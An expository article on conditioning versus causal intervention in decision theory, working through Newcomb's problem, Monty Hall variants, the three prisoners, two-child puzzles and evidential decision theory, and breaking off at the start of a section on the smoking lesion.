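# Conditioning and Causal Intervention in Formal Decision Theory: Newcomb's Problem, Monty Hall and Related Puzzles

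## Two puzzles and why they are used to test formal theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when the result of each act depends on facts the agent does not know. The usual method is to assign a value to every possible result, weight the values by their probabilities, and choose the act with the highest average. To calculate the average for an act, the agent must suppose that she performs it, which she can do in two ways. She can condition on the act, which means keeping only the possibilities in which she performs it and rescaling their probabilities to sum to one, as if she had learned that she did it. Or she can intervene, which means setting the act from outside, cutting its dependence on its usual causes and leaving all other causal relations unchanged. For example, a falling barometer needle is a reason to expect rain, unless someone has pushed the needle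 down with a finger.

In most everyday choices, conditioning and causal intervention rank the acts alike. To distinguish them, philosophers use small artificial puzzles, above all Newcomb's problem, in which an agent chooses after someone has already predicted the choice. The Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about a game show, involves no dispute over how to rank acts, but it is the standard exercise in conditioning correctly, and the tools it requires also apply to puzzles like Newcomb's.

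### Monty Hall

The statistician Steve Selvin gave the puzzle its game-show form in 1975. It became famous in 1990, when Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's version in her column in Parade magazine. According to Utah State University's *The Monty Hall Problem*, over a thousand people with PhDs thought her correct solution wrong and wrote in to berate her. The reader's question, which Wikipedia's article *Monty Hall problem* reproduces, has a host who knows where the car is open a door with a goat behind it and offer the player a switch. The wording leaves open whether the host had to open a door at all, and how he chose if both of the other doors hid goats. The answer depends on both, so here are the rules in full:

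1. A car is behind one of three doors (Left, Middle, Right), each with probability 1/3. Goats are behind the other two.
2. The player picks a door, which stays shut for now.
3. The host, who knows where the car is, always opens a door. He never opens the player's door or the door that hides the car.
4. If that leaves him two doors to choose from, he picks one at random, with equal chances.
5. He always offers the player the chance to switch to the other closed door.

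In *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems*, Di Lavore, Jacobs and Román (2024) work through the case in which the player picks Middle and the host opens Left. A *state* is one way the unknown facts could be, and a *joint probability* is the probability that two things are both true. The car is behind Middle with probability 1/3, and if it is there the host opens Left half the time, so the joint probability of "car behind Middle, host opens Left" is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The same method gives the other joint probabilities.

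| | Host opens Left | Host opens Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind Left | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Car behind Middle | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Car behind Right | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

When the host opens Left, the player keeps the first column, which sums to 1/2, and divides each entry by that sum to get *conditional probabilities*. The probability that the car is behind Middle given that the host opens Left, written P(Middle | opens Left), is 1/6 ÷ 1/2 = 1/3. For Right it is 1/3 ÷ 1/2 = 2/3, so the player should switch.

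Bayes' rule gives the same number without the table. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If H is "the car is behind Right" and E is "the host opens Left", the right-hand side is (1 × 1/3) ÷ 1/2 = 2/3. In *On the Monty Hall Problem*, Selvin (1975) did a similar calculation with car keys hidden in boxes, and found a probability of 1/3 that the keys are in the contestant's box and 2/3 that they are in the box still on the table.

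The host was certain to open Left if the car was behind Right, but had only an even chance of opening Left if the car was behind Middle, so his opening Left favours Right over Middle by two to one. The answer of one half each is tempting because two closed doors remain, but it is wrong.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised his puzzle in 1960 and never published it. Slate's *thinking inside the boxes* (2002) recounts that the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay.

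An agent faces two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps the contents of whatever she takes. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. Nothing she does now can change the contents. She knows all this, and she knows that the predictor is right with probability R for one-boxers and two-boxers alike.

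Her acts are the rows below and the states are the columns.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The probability of each state given each act comes from the predictor's accuracy.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Given one-boxing | R | 1 − R |
| Given two-boxing | 1 − R | R |

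*Utility* measures how much the agent wants a result, and for simplicity we assume it equals the dollars received. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by the probabilities of the states. With the probabilities in the second table, one-boxing has an expected utility of R × 1,000,000 and two-boxing has an expected utility of 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) gives the figures at R = 0.9 as $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected utility whenever R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

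The rival argument, for taking both boxes, needs no probabilities. One act *dominates* another if it gives a better result in every state. In the payoff table, if the opaque box is full, taking both yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000, and if it is empty, taking both yields $1,000 rather than nothing. The box's contents are already fixed, so the agent is $1,000 better off taking both in either case.

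Nozick returned to the two arguments in 1974, when Martin Gardner invited him to respond to readers' letters in *Scientific American*. Many of the letters printed or described in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* object that the dominance argument works only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, that is, when each state has the same probability whichever act one takes. The usual states in Newcomb's problem are not independent of the acts. They can be replaced with two that are, "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", but then neither act dominates. If the predictor is right, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the predictor is wrong, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays nothing.

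Nozick had considered that restriction in 1969 and rejected it. In his example, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of an inherited disease that kills in the mid-thirties, and the gene for it also produces a tendency towards scholarly behaviour. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought that if the son chose baseball for that reason, his reasoning would be "perfectly wild", since his choice has no influence on who his father is. On this view dominance applies as long as the act does not influence the state, however strongly the two are correlated. Nozick did not think the example settled Newcomb's problem, because whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, and anyone who offers a parallel has to explain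 why it isn't.

Two-boxers expect the predictor to have foreseen their choice, so they expect to get $1,000. They think that taking one box would have left them with nothing.

Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Another 13 thought the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, four thought the predictor's existence leads to a contradiction, and five recommended some form of cheating. Professional philosophers lean toward taking both boxes. Spencer's *Newcomb's Problem* reports a survey in which about 55% of them took a side, and about 60% of those favored both boxes.

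### What each puzzle can test

Both puzzles fit in a small table, so anyone can check by hand what a theory or formal language yields. If a formalisation of Monty Hall gives the answer one half, one can find the mistake by reading it line by line.

Both puzzles also depend on details that informal descriptions often leave out. Di Lavore and colleagues calculate that if the host opens Left by accident and there is no car behind it, the remaining doors are equally likely to hide the car, even though the player sees the same open door. Selvin's correspondent Benjamin King had already pointed out in 1975 that the solution depends on assumptions about the host's behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, some of Gardner's readers would choose differently if the predictor made the forecast after they had begun to think about the problem, because their thinking could then affect it.

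Both puzzles are difficult because they involve a correlation with a hidden fact. In Monty Hall, the host's choice of door depends on where the car is. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice of boxes is correlated with the contents of the opaque box because the predictor examined the agent beforehand. The solver has to decide what to make of the correlation, and she can't do that using a notation that omits how it arose.

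The two puzzles test different things, however. Monty Hall has an agreed answer once the five rules are in place. A formal language passes if its user can write down the rules and get 2/3, and can write down the accidental version and get 1/2. Newcomb's problem has no agreed answer, so a theory does not fail just because it favours one box. The puzzle is useful because it separates theories that agree elsewhere. Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by expected utility conditional on the act, and on the standard reading it favours taking one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the outcomes they would bring about, holding fixed what they cannot affect, and it favours taking both. When an act is no evidence about anything it cannot affect, the two theories give the same ranking, so such choices cannot reveal which theory an agent follows. To pass this test, a formal language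 must let its user write down both calculations and see from the notation which one she has made.

### Is Newcomb's problem well posed?

A puzzle can distinguish between theories only if it describes a definite choice, and some critics deny that Newcomb's problem does. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, concluded that no conceivable situation satisfies everything people naturally take the problem to specify. *Demons, Deceivers And Liars* (2006) collects several such opinions as the "no box" view, which holds that the problem is ill-formed and so has no right choice. Richard Jeffrey, whose theory of expected utility Nozick had set against dominance, came to reject Newcomb problems as genuine decision problems in 2004.

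José Luis Bermúdez has a more specific complaint about where the agent's probabilities come from. As Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, an agent in a realistic case can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further information about the prediction, so P(state | act) equals P(state), and EDT and CDT agree. Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if the two theories disagree about it, so by his definition realistic cases are not Newcomb problems. Gallow adds that philosophers use the name inconsistently even within a single volume. Huw Price and Yang Liu apply it to a choice that they think the agent should regard as causing the earlier prediction, but James Joyce's definition excludes such a case.

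Another worry is that "highly accurate" is ambiguous. In *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975), Levi took it to mean that the predictor is right in a large share of all cases. A predictor with no skill can meet this standard. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes and the predictor forecasts two-boxing for everybody. The predictor is then right 99% of the time, but every one-boxer finds the opaque box empty, so even someone who conditions on the act should take both. The overall success rate therefore does not supply the second table above, and Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution.

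Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games, which factor the joint probability of choice and prediction differently. The first game factors it into P(choice) × P(prediction | choice). The agent sets the first factor and the predictor's accuracy fixes the second, so the agent should take one box. The second game factors it into P(prediction) × P(choice | prediction). The predictor sets the first factor, and the agent, who does not know the prediction, is free to make her choice independent of it, so she should take both boxes.

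The two games are incompatible. Let z be the probability that the agent takes both boxes. If the predictor has accuracy R, the odds of two-boxing to one-boxing are Rz : (1 − R)(1 − z) when the prediction was "both", and (1 − R)z : R(1 − z) when it was "one". The choice is independent of the prediction only if these odds are equal. Unless z is 0 or 1, that requires R² = (1 − R)², so R = 1/2. If the predictor is any more accurate, an agent with some chance of making either choice cannot make her choice independent of the prediction. Wolpert and Benford infer that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed" until someone specifies which game it is, and that the predictor's perfection is irrelevant, since the conflict also arises at lower accuracies.

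Neal replies that the second game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is essential to Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer can accept that prediction and choice are correlated and still deny that the choice affects the prediction. This seems right as an account of what two-boxers believe, since few of them think the predictor is guessing. The algebra is still correct, but a joint probability does not specify whether the choice influences the prediction, the prediction influences the choice, or some earlier condition of the agent influences both. Wolpert and Benford wanted to do without causality, and their difficulty is good evidence that probabilities alone are not enough to state the problem.

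Neal's remedy is to write out what the problem requires. His thirteen conditions, somewhat shortened, are these:

- (a) The participants are human beings.
- (b) The pool of participants includes some who end up taking one box, some who end up taking both, and people inclined to think carefully.
- (c) The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future directly.
- (d) The predictor may examine participants, without significant harm and without altering how they think except in mundane ways, such as by boring them.
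- (e) The predictor then makes the forecast and fills the boxes, and no one can change the contents later.
- (f) After that, the participant has ample time, with pencil and paper, to deliberate.
- (g) She may have thought about the question before, but she is free to reconsider and reach a different conclusion.
- (h) She takes one box or both and receives the money inside.
- (i) The predictor is right with the same probability R about those who take one box and those who take both.
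- (j) She believes, on strong evidence, that she knows the whole set-up, including R, though of course not the prediction.
- (k) Given either choice, nothing else she knows should move her probability that the predictor is right away from R.
- (l) She cares only about the money, in proportion to its amount.
- (m) Only this episode counts. She has no reputation to build and no concern for other participants or for the predictor's wealth.

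Condition (i) deals with Levi's ambiguity by stipulation. Condition (k) is the hard one to satisfy, and Bermúdez's complaint applies to it. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle with a 99% record asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Taking only that box would no longer be evidence that it contains a million, and EDT and CDT agree that she should take both.

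Randomising also breaks condition (k). Suppose half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the two groups apart perfectly. The predictor is then right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers, as (i) requires. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the forecast was "one box", so the predictor is certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes two. Nozick blocked such cases by having the predictor leave the box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal finds this arbitrary, comparable to penalising people whose deliberations involve logarithms. For these cases, Neal requires only that the participant's overall probability of a correct prediction be R.

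There is disagreement about how large R must be. Nozick presumed that at 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this, and Gallow introduces the puzzle with a predictor who is right 60% of the time. If any R above 0.5005 is enough, the predictor needs no exotic powers. Records of how often people of various kinds have taken one box might be enough, and Neal offers schemes of this sort in answer to Bermúdez. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* instead proposes using a drug or procedure that temporarily blocks memory formation. The experimenter would run the game on two successive days and fill the second day's boxes according to the first day's choice.

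Lower accuracy has a drawback, however. A participant who faces a predictor with a 90% record can tell herself that she is among the 10% it gets wrong, and then (k) fails for her. At 99.99% that is much harder to believe, but it is also much harder to believe that such a predictor could exist.

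## Conditioning on a report: the Monty Hall family

Most wrong answers to Monty Hall come from conditioning on the wrong event and then doing the arithmetic correctly. The player has picked Middle, and the host has opened Left to reveal a goat. If she conditions on "the car is not behind Left", she keeps the Middle and Right rows of the table of joint probabilities. Each row totals 1/3, so rescaling gives each door 1/2. She should instead condition on "the host opens Left", which gave 1/3 for Middle and 2/3 for Right.

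The two events differ by a single cell. The probability that the car is not behind Left is 2/3, but the probability that the host opens Left is 1/2. The difference of 1/6 is the case in which the car is behind Middle and the host opens Right. The player can see that this did not happen. If she includes it anyway, she gives Middle a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/6, equal to Right's, and switching appears to have no advantage.

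In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2003) call the set of three car positions the "naive space". Their "sophisticated space" consists of complete histories, each pairing a car position with what the host then does. Conditioning gives the right answer in the sophisticated space, but assigning probabilities to the histories requires the *reporting protocol*, the rule that fixes which message or observation occurs in each possible state of the world. The open left door counts as a report even if nobody speaks.

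### A host with a favourite door

Suppose the host need not choose fairly between two goats. When the car is behind Middle, he opens Left with probability q and Right with probability 1 − q. The other rules are unchanged.

| | Host opens Left | Host opens Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car behind Left | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Car behind Middle | q/3 | (1 − q)/3 | 1/3 |
| Car behind Right | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
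| Total | (1 + q)/3 | (2 − q)/3 | 1 |

Dividing the Middle entry in the left-hand column by the column's total gives

P(Middle | opens Left) = (q/3) ÷ ((1 + q)/3) = q/(1 + q).

At q = 1/2 the posterior for Middle is 1/3, the standard answer. At q = 0 the host avoids Left whenever he can, so he opens it only if the car is behind Right. At q = 1 he opens Left whenever he can, and the posterior for Middle is 1/2. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, derives both extremes from one story, in which an exhausted host crawls to the lowest-numbered door he is allowed to open. If he opens the lower-numbered of the two unpicked doors, staying and switching are equally likely to win. If he opens the higher-numbered one, switching is certain to win.

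Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, states the result as odds. After the host opens Left, the odds of Right to Middle are 1 : q, and since q cannot exceed 1, staying is never better than switching.

A player who always switches wins in two cells of the table: car behind Right with Left opened, and car behind Left with Right opened. Each has probability 1/3 and neither depends on q, so she wins 2/3 of the time whatever the host's bias. The bias affects only her chance of winning given which door he opens. With q = 1, the host opens Left in two thirds of all games, and she wins half of those. He opens Right in the remaining third, and she wins them all. Gill adds that because switching is never worse than staying after either door is opened, no rule that switches only sometimes can beat 2/3.

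A popular explanation of Monty Hall does not distinguish this average from the posterior. According to this explanation, the player's door began with a 1/3 chance of hiding the car, and she already knew that the host would reveal a goat, so the chance must still be 1/3. The argument leaves out how the host chooses between two goats, so it would also give 1/3 when q = 1, where the answer is 1/2. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis collect many published versions by mathematicians and philosophers. Rosenthal called a similar argument "shaky" in 2008, but Fallis and Lewis report that he endorsed this one a year later.

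The argument does establish that the posteriors for Middle, weighted by how often the host opens each door, average 1/3. To show that the posterior is 1/3 whichever door he opens, we must also assume that the host is fair. Left and Right are then interchangeable, so the two posteriors are equal and each is 1/3. Gill learnt this fix from the mathematician Boris Tsirelson on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and considers it the most elegant proof of the standard answer.

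### When the host slips

Monty Fall is Rosenthal's name for the accidental version of the game, in which the host slips on a banana peel and pushes open a door that happens not to hide the car. Suppose he is equally likely to fall against Left or Right, wherever the car is. If the car is behind Middle or Right, the player sees a goat behind Left with probability 1/2. If it is behind Left, she can't see a goat there. The doors started out equally likely, so once she sees a goat behind Left, Middle and Right each have probability 1/2. The slip acts like an intervention on the host's choice of door.

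Rosenthal's general rule is Bayes' rule for hypotheses that start out equally likely. The posterior probability of each hypothesis is proportional to the probability of the observation under that hypothesis. This rule can be applied to any host. The last host in the table below, whom Fallis and Lewis call Mean Monty, opens a door only when the player has already picked the car.

| How the host behaves | Chance of seeing a goat behind Left if the car is behind Middle | The same chance if the car is behind Right | Posterior for Middle |
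|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses fairly between two goats | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Avoids Left if he can | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Opens Left if he can | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Falls against a door at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the player has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The player sees the same goat behind the same door in every row. If the host falls and opens another door at random, always switching no longer wins 2/3 of the time. He exposes the car in a third of all games, switching wins in another third, and staying wins in the remaining third.

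In *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, Pynes argues against Rosenthal that Monty Fall is logically equivalent to the original problem, and offers a different version in which the chances are even. Monty Fall and the original would be equivalent if the accident could never have exposed the car. Rosenthal's wording, that the door "just happens not to contain the car", seems meant to rule that out, but the puzzle would be clearer if it stated the protocol explicitly.

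### Three prisoners

An older puzzle has the same structure. In the version that Di Lavore and colleagues use, a governor picks one of three condemned prisoners, A, B and C, at random and pardons him. The warden knows who was pardoned but may not tell any prisoner his own fate. Prisoner A asks which of the other two will die, and the warden answers "B". A's pardon corresponds to the car being behind the door the player chose, and the warden's answer corresponds to the host opening another door.

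If A conditions on the fact that B will die, his chance of a pardon rises from 1/3 to 1/2. But he could have reasoned the same way if the warden had named C, so merely imagining the conversation would entitle him to 1/2. Falk (1992) notes that the other two prisoners could imagine it too. Each of the three would then have a chance of 1/2, and the probabilities would sum to more than one.

The argument wrongly treats "B will die" and "C will die" as mutually exclusive, when both are true if A gets the pardon. The warden's two possible answers are mutually exclusive, so A's posteriors after them, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to his prior of 1/3. If the warden names B, and chooses fairly whenever he could name either man, A's probability of a pardon stays at 1/3 and C's rises to 2/3. If he instead names B with probability q when he could name either, A's posterior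 after hearing "B" is q/(1 + q), as with the doors.

Neufeld and Finnestad (2021) describe Judea Pearl's remedy in *One game show, two boys, two aces, three prisoners*. Pearl gives the report its own variable. If the governor pardons A, B is certain to die, but the warden is not certain to say so. Bayes' rule should use the probability that the warden says B will die.

### When the content of a report is enough

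One can ignore the protocol behind a report under a condition called *coarsening at random*, which Heitjan and Rubin introduced in 1991. Let U be the set of states compatible with a truthful report. Conditioning on U alone gives the right probabilities if and only if the report is equally likely in every state in U that has positive probability.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior of a state w in U is proportional to P(w) × P(report | w). If P(report | w) is the same for every state in U, it cancels when we normalize, leaving P(w)/P(U), the result of conditioning on U. If it varies, the states that were more likely to produce the report gain probability relative to the others.

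In Monty Hall, if the host opens Left, the car can be behind Middle or Right. He opens Left with probability 1 if the car is behind Right and with probability q if it is behind Middle, so the condition requires q = 1. The formula gives the same result, because q/(1 + q) equals 1/2 only at q = 1. But with q = 1, the host opens Right only if the car is behind Left. If he opens Right, the posterior for Middle is therefore 0, while conditioning on "not behind Right" still gives 1/2, so no value of q makes the shortcut right for both doors.

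Grünwald and Halpern show that this is typical. Their argument covers any two possible reports whose contents overlap, provided the truth may lie inside or outside the overlap. A state compatible with only one of the reports must produce that report every time. The condition then requires every state in the overlap to produce that report every time too, so none of them can produce the other. But the other report sometimes occurs in states outside the overlap, so the condition fails for it.

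*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) describes someone who sees the outcome of a die roll and announces either that it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, choosing at random when both are true. If the die is fair and the announcement is {1, 2, 3, 4}, conditioning on its content gives each of the four numbers probability 1/4. The correct probabilities are 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4, because a 3 or a 4 would have led to the other announcement half the time.

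The shortcut is always safe if no two possible reports overlap. If the player asks "Is the car behind Left?" and the host must answer truthfully, then "no" leaves Middle and Right at 1/2 each. The shortcut is also safe if the choice of which question gets answered does not depend on the state. Grünwald and Halpern describe a sensor picked at random without regard to the state, and Monty Fall fits that description because the slip selects a door, and opening it reveals what is behind it. Statisticians rely on this condition when data are missing. In the simplest case, gaps can be ignored if the chance that a value goes missing does not depend on the value.

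But the sophisticated space can be very hard to write down. In the Judy Benjamin problem, a lost soldier hears over the radio that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area, and then the radio fails. To condition properly, she would need a list of everything headquarters might have said and when, which she could hardly have made before the call.

### Two children and two aces

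In *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982) argue that a probability space for a puzzle of this kind should represent both the outcome and the procedure that revealed it. Their best-known example is the two-child puzzle. Mr Smith has two children, and at least one is a boy. How likely is it that both are boys?

Four kinds of family are equally likely: two boys, an older boy and a younger girl, an older girl and a younger boy, and two girls. Striking out the two girls leaves three, so the textbook answer is 1/3. Now add the protocol. A family with two boys always produces the report "boy", and we can let r be the probability that a mixed family does. There are two kinds of mixed family, so

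P(two boys | report) = (1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 2 × r/4) = 1/(1 + 2r).

If one meets Mr Smith at a gathering for parents of boy scouts, any family with a boy might have been there, which suggests r = 1 and an answer of 1/3. If one instead glimpses a child through the window and it is a boy, r = 1/2, because a mixed family would have shown a girl half the time. The answer is then 1/2, as Rosenthal finds for the same story with girls. Coarsening at random holds only when r = 1, because only then is the report equally likely in all three kinds of family. *Variations on the two-child problem* (2023) makes the same diagnosis and extends it to a version in which one child is a boy named Adam.

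If Mr Smith has at least one boy born on a Tuesday, counting the possible families gives a probability of 13/27 that he has two boys. The count gives the same answer for every other day of the week, and every boy was born on some day, but it does not follow that the answer is 13/27 when no day is specified. A family can have both a Tuesday boy and a Wednesday boy, so the seven cases overlap and the argument by cases fails, as it did for the prisoners. Neufeld and Finnestad report Ruma Falk's discussion of the difficulty and calculate that if one draws a family, then draws a child from it, and the child is a Tuesday boy, the answer is 1/2. Gelman (2010), in *Hype about conditional probability puzzles*, complains that the usual presentation hides the most important part. The puzzle begins with a man announcing that he has a boy born on a Tuesday, so the solver needs a model of what else he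 might have announced.

Glenn Shafer used a puzzle about two aces in 1985 to argue for protocols. A dealer has four cards, the ace and deuce of hearts and the ace and deuce of spades, and deals two of them to a colleague. She has both aces with probability 1/6. If she answers yes to "Do you have an ace?", this rises to 1/5. If she answers yes to "Do you have the ace of hearts?", it rises to 1/3. Now suppose the dealer asks only whether she has an ace, and she says yes and adds that she has the ace of hearts. If she always names the suit of an ace she holds, and names hearts with probability s when she has both aces, the probability that she has both is s/(s + 2). This is 1/5 if she is equally likely to name either suit and 1/3 if she always prefers hearts. The dealer cannot choose between these values without some view of why she volunteered the suit.

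Shafer softened his position in *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* (1992). He still held that conditioning is "strictly legitimate" only if the model includes a protocol for new information, but he allowed that a Bayesian argument without one can be persuasive if nothing has systematically biased the choice of what to condition on. He admitted that he could not make this requirement precise except by specifying a random mechanism for the choice, which would supply the missing protocol. The three prisoners problem fails even this weaker test, because the warden always gives an answer that leaves A's pardon possible.

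### What to do when nobody knows q

A prisoner may not know how the warden chooses between two names, and a contestant may know just as little about how her host chooses between two doors. Textbooks usually just assume that the two options are equally likely (q = 1/2). Gill calls this "solution driven science", meaning that the writer wants to use conditional probability and adds whatever assumptions it needs. He blames the same habit of treating unspecified distributions as uniform or normal for the miscarriage of justice against the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk. He sees Monty Hall as a problem in mathematical modelling, in which the solver has to translate vos Savant's words into a mathematical problem, apply the solution to the original game, and justify each assumption.

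He also points out that vos Savant's correspondent asked what to do. For that, much weaker assumptions are enough:

- If the player's first pick has a 1/3 chance of being right, always switching wins 2/3 of the time. She can guarantee that chance by picking at random, even if the producers have a favourite place to hide the car.
- If the car is equally likely to be behind each door, no other strategy does better.
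- Only the claim that switching wins with probability 2/3 *after each particular door* needs the fair host as well.

Gill treats the game as a contest between player and host. Picking at random and then switching guarantees the player at least a 2/3 chance of winning, and she can't do better if the host hides the car at random and chooses fairly between goats. Fallis and Lewis are less troubled by the gaps in vos Savant's wording, because readers of puzzles know to treat possibilities as equally likely unless told otherwise. That seems right as a defence of 2/3 in a textbook, but a contestant facing an actual host is better off with Gill's argument, which gives her a reason to switch without requiring her to believe anything about q.

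She could instead put a probability distribution over q. If it is symmetric about 1/2, she expects the host to open either door equally often when he has a choice, and her posterior for Middle is 1/3 again. Averaging q/(1 + q) over this distribution gives the wrong answer, about 0.307 if the distribution is uniform, because it ignores the fact that opening Left is evidence that q is high. Gill reports that a much-cited 1991 paper by Morgan and colleagues contained an error about such symmetric priors, and that two Wikipedia editors noticed it about twenty years later.

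She can instead refuse to put any probability on q and calculate with its whole range. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, built a programming language for this. It has ordinary coin flips and "Knightian" ones, whose bias may be anything from 0 to 1, and a program returns the lowest and highest probability of a result. Their Monty Hall program uses a Knightian coin for the host's choice between two goats and has the player always switch. It returns the interval [2/3, 2/3], and they conclude that the host's bias has no effect on her chance of winning by switching.

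That is true of the plan, but the program does not condition on which door the host opened. Once the host opens Left, q/(1 + q) can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the chance that switching wins can be anything from 1/2 to 1. The interval is the same if the host opens Right. So a player who starts with a probability of exactly 1/3 for Middle knows that she will have only a range after the host opens a door, whichever door it is. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. Shafer's *On the History and Limitations of Probability Updating* (2021) discusses work by Gong and Meng, who trace several classic paradoxes of conditional probability to imprecise probabilities and find that the notion of updating itself becomes problematic when probabilities are imprecise.

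If switching is free, the range poses no problem, because no value in it favours staying. Suppose instead that the player must pay a quarter of the car's value to switch. Before any door opens, the plan of paying and switching is worth 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12 of a car, against 1/3 for staying, whatever q is. After Left opens, switching improves her chance of winning by (1 − q)/(1 + q), which exceeds the fee only if q is below 3/5. If she doesn't know q, she now cannot tell whether to carry out the plan, even though it was better for every q before the door opened.

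*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2025) uses Monty Hall as a case study for a stricter approach, which gives every unspecified choice to an adversary and accepts a conclusion only if it holds however the adversary chooses. The order of events matters, because an adversary who must match a fair coin succeeds half the time if he commits himself before the flip, but as often as he likes if he chooses afterwards. The host also moves after the car is in place and knows where it is, so he can change what an open door is evidence for, but he cannot reduce the switcher's 2/3 chance of winning.

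Liell-Cock and Staton also give a two-child problem in which one child is human, and a boy with probability 1/2, while the other is an adopted alien, and a boy with unknown probability a. Given at least one boy, the probability of two is a/(1 + a), which ranges from 0 to 1/2. The formula matches the one for the biased host, although a describes the child and q describes the reporter. Their program conditions only on there being at least one boy. To model uncertainty about how that fact came to be reported, it would need another Knightian coin for the reporter.

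## Conditioning on one's own act: evidential decision theory

In Monty Hall, the player conditions on something the host does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) has an agent condition in the same way on something she does herself. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). If u(a, s) is the utility of doing act a in state s, the value of a is

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s),

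where the sum runs over all the states s. Philosophers often call V(a) the act's "news value", because it measures how glad the agent would be to learn that she was going to do a. Di Lavore and Román (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories*, turn the theory into a calculus of diagrams, and describe it as prescribing the act we observe ourselves to have done in the best possible outcome.

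An act can raise the probability of a state by causing it or merely by being a sign of it. The formula has no term for causation, so both kinds of increase affect V(a) in the same way.

### Any division into states will do

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She lists two states, "I pass" and "I fail", notices that not studying is more fun in both, and concludes that she should not study. This ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing. Jeffrey's formula corrects the mistake without changing the states. Suppose she passes with probability 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. Her utilities for passing and failing are 1 and −8 if she studies, and 5 and −2 if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of −0.6.

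In fact V(a) is the same whichever states she lists. Suppose we split a state s into two smaller ones, s₁ and s₂. For Jeffrey, the utility of doing a in s is itself an average over the smaller states:

u(a, s) = P(s₁ | a, s) × u(a, s₁) + P(s₂ | a, s) × u(a, s₂).

Since P(s | a) × P(s₁ | a, s) = P(s₁ | a), and likewise for s₂, multiplying both sides by P(s | a) shows that the term for s equals the sum of the terms for s₁ and s₂. Splitting s therefore leaves the total unchanged. Any two ways of dividing up the possibilities have a common refinement, which we get by crossing one with the other, so both give the same V(a).

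This resolves the difficulty that Gardner's correspondents found in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing dominates on one list of states but not on another. With either list, Jeffrey's formula gives the same expected utilities as before, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both at R = 0.9. We can also express the 0.5005 threshold for R as a difference between two conditional probabilities. EDT favours one box as long as P(full | one box) exceeds P(full | both boxes) by more than 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one.

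The same arithmetic leads to the strange advice that an agent should pay to remain ignorant of a fact that is already settled. In an exercise that the textbook traces to Brian Skyrms, the predictor threatens to reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent pays a large fee, say $100,000. If she sees the contents, she will take both boxes, whatever she sees. Refusing to pay is therefore as strong a sign as two-boxing that the opaque box is empty, and at R = 0.9 its expected value is $101,000. Paying and then taking one box has an expected value of $800,000, so EDT recommends paying.

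### The smoking lesion

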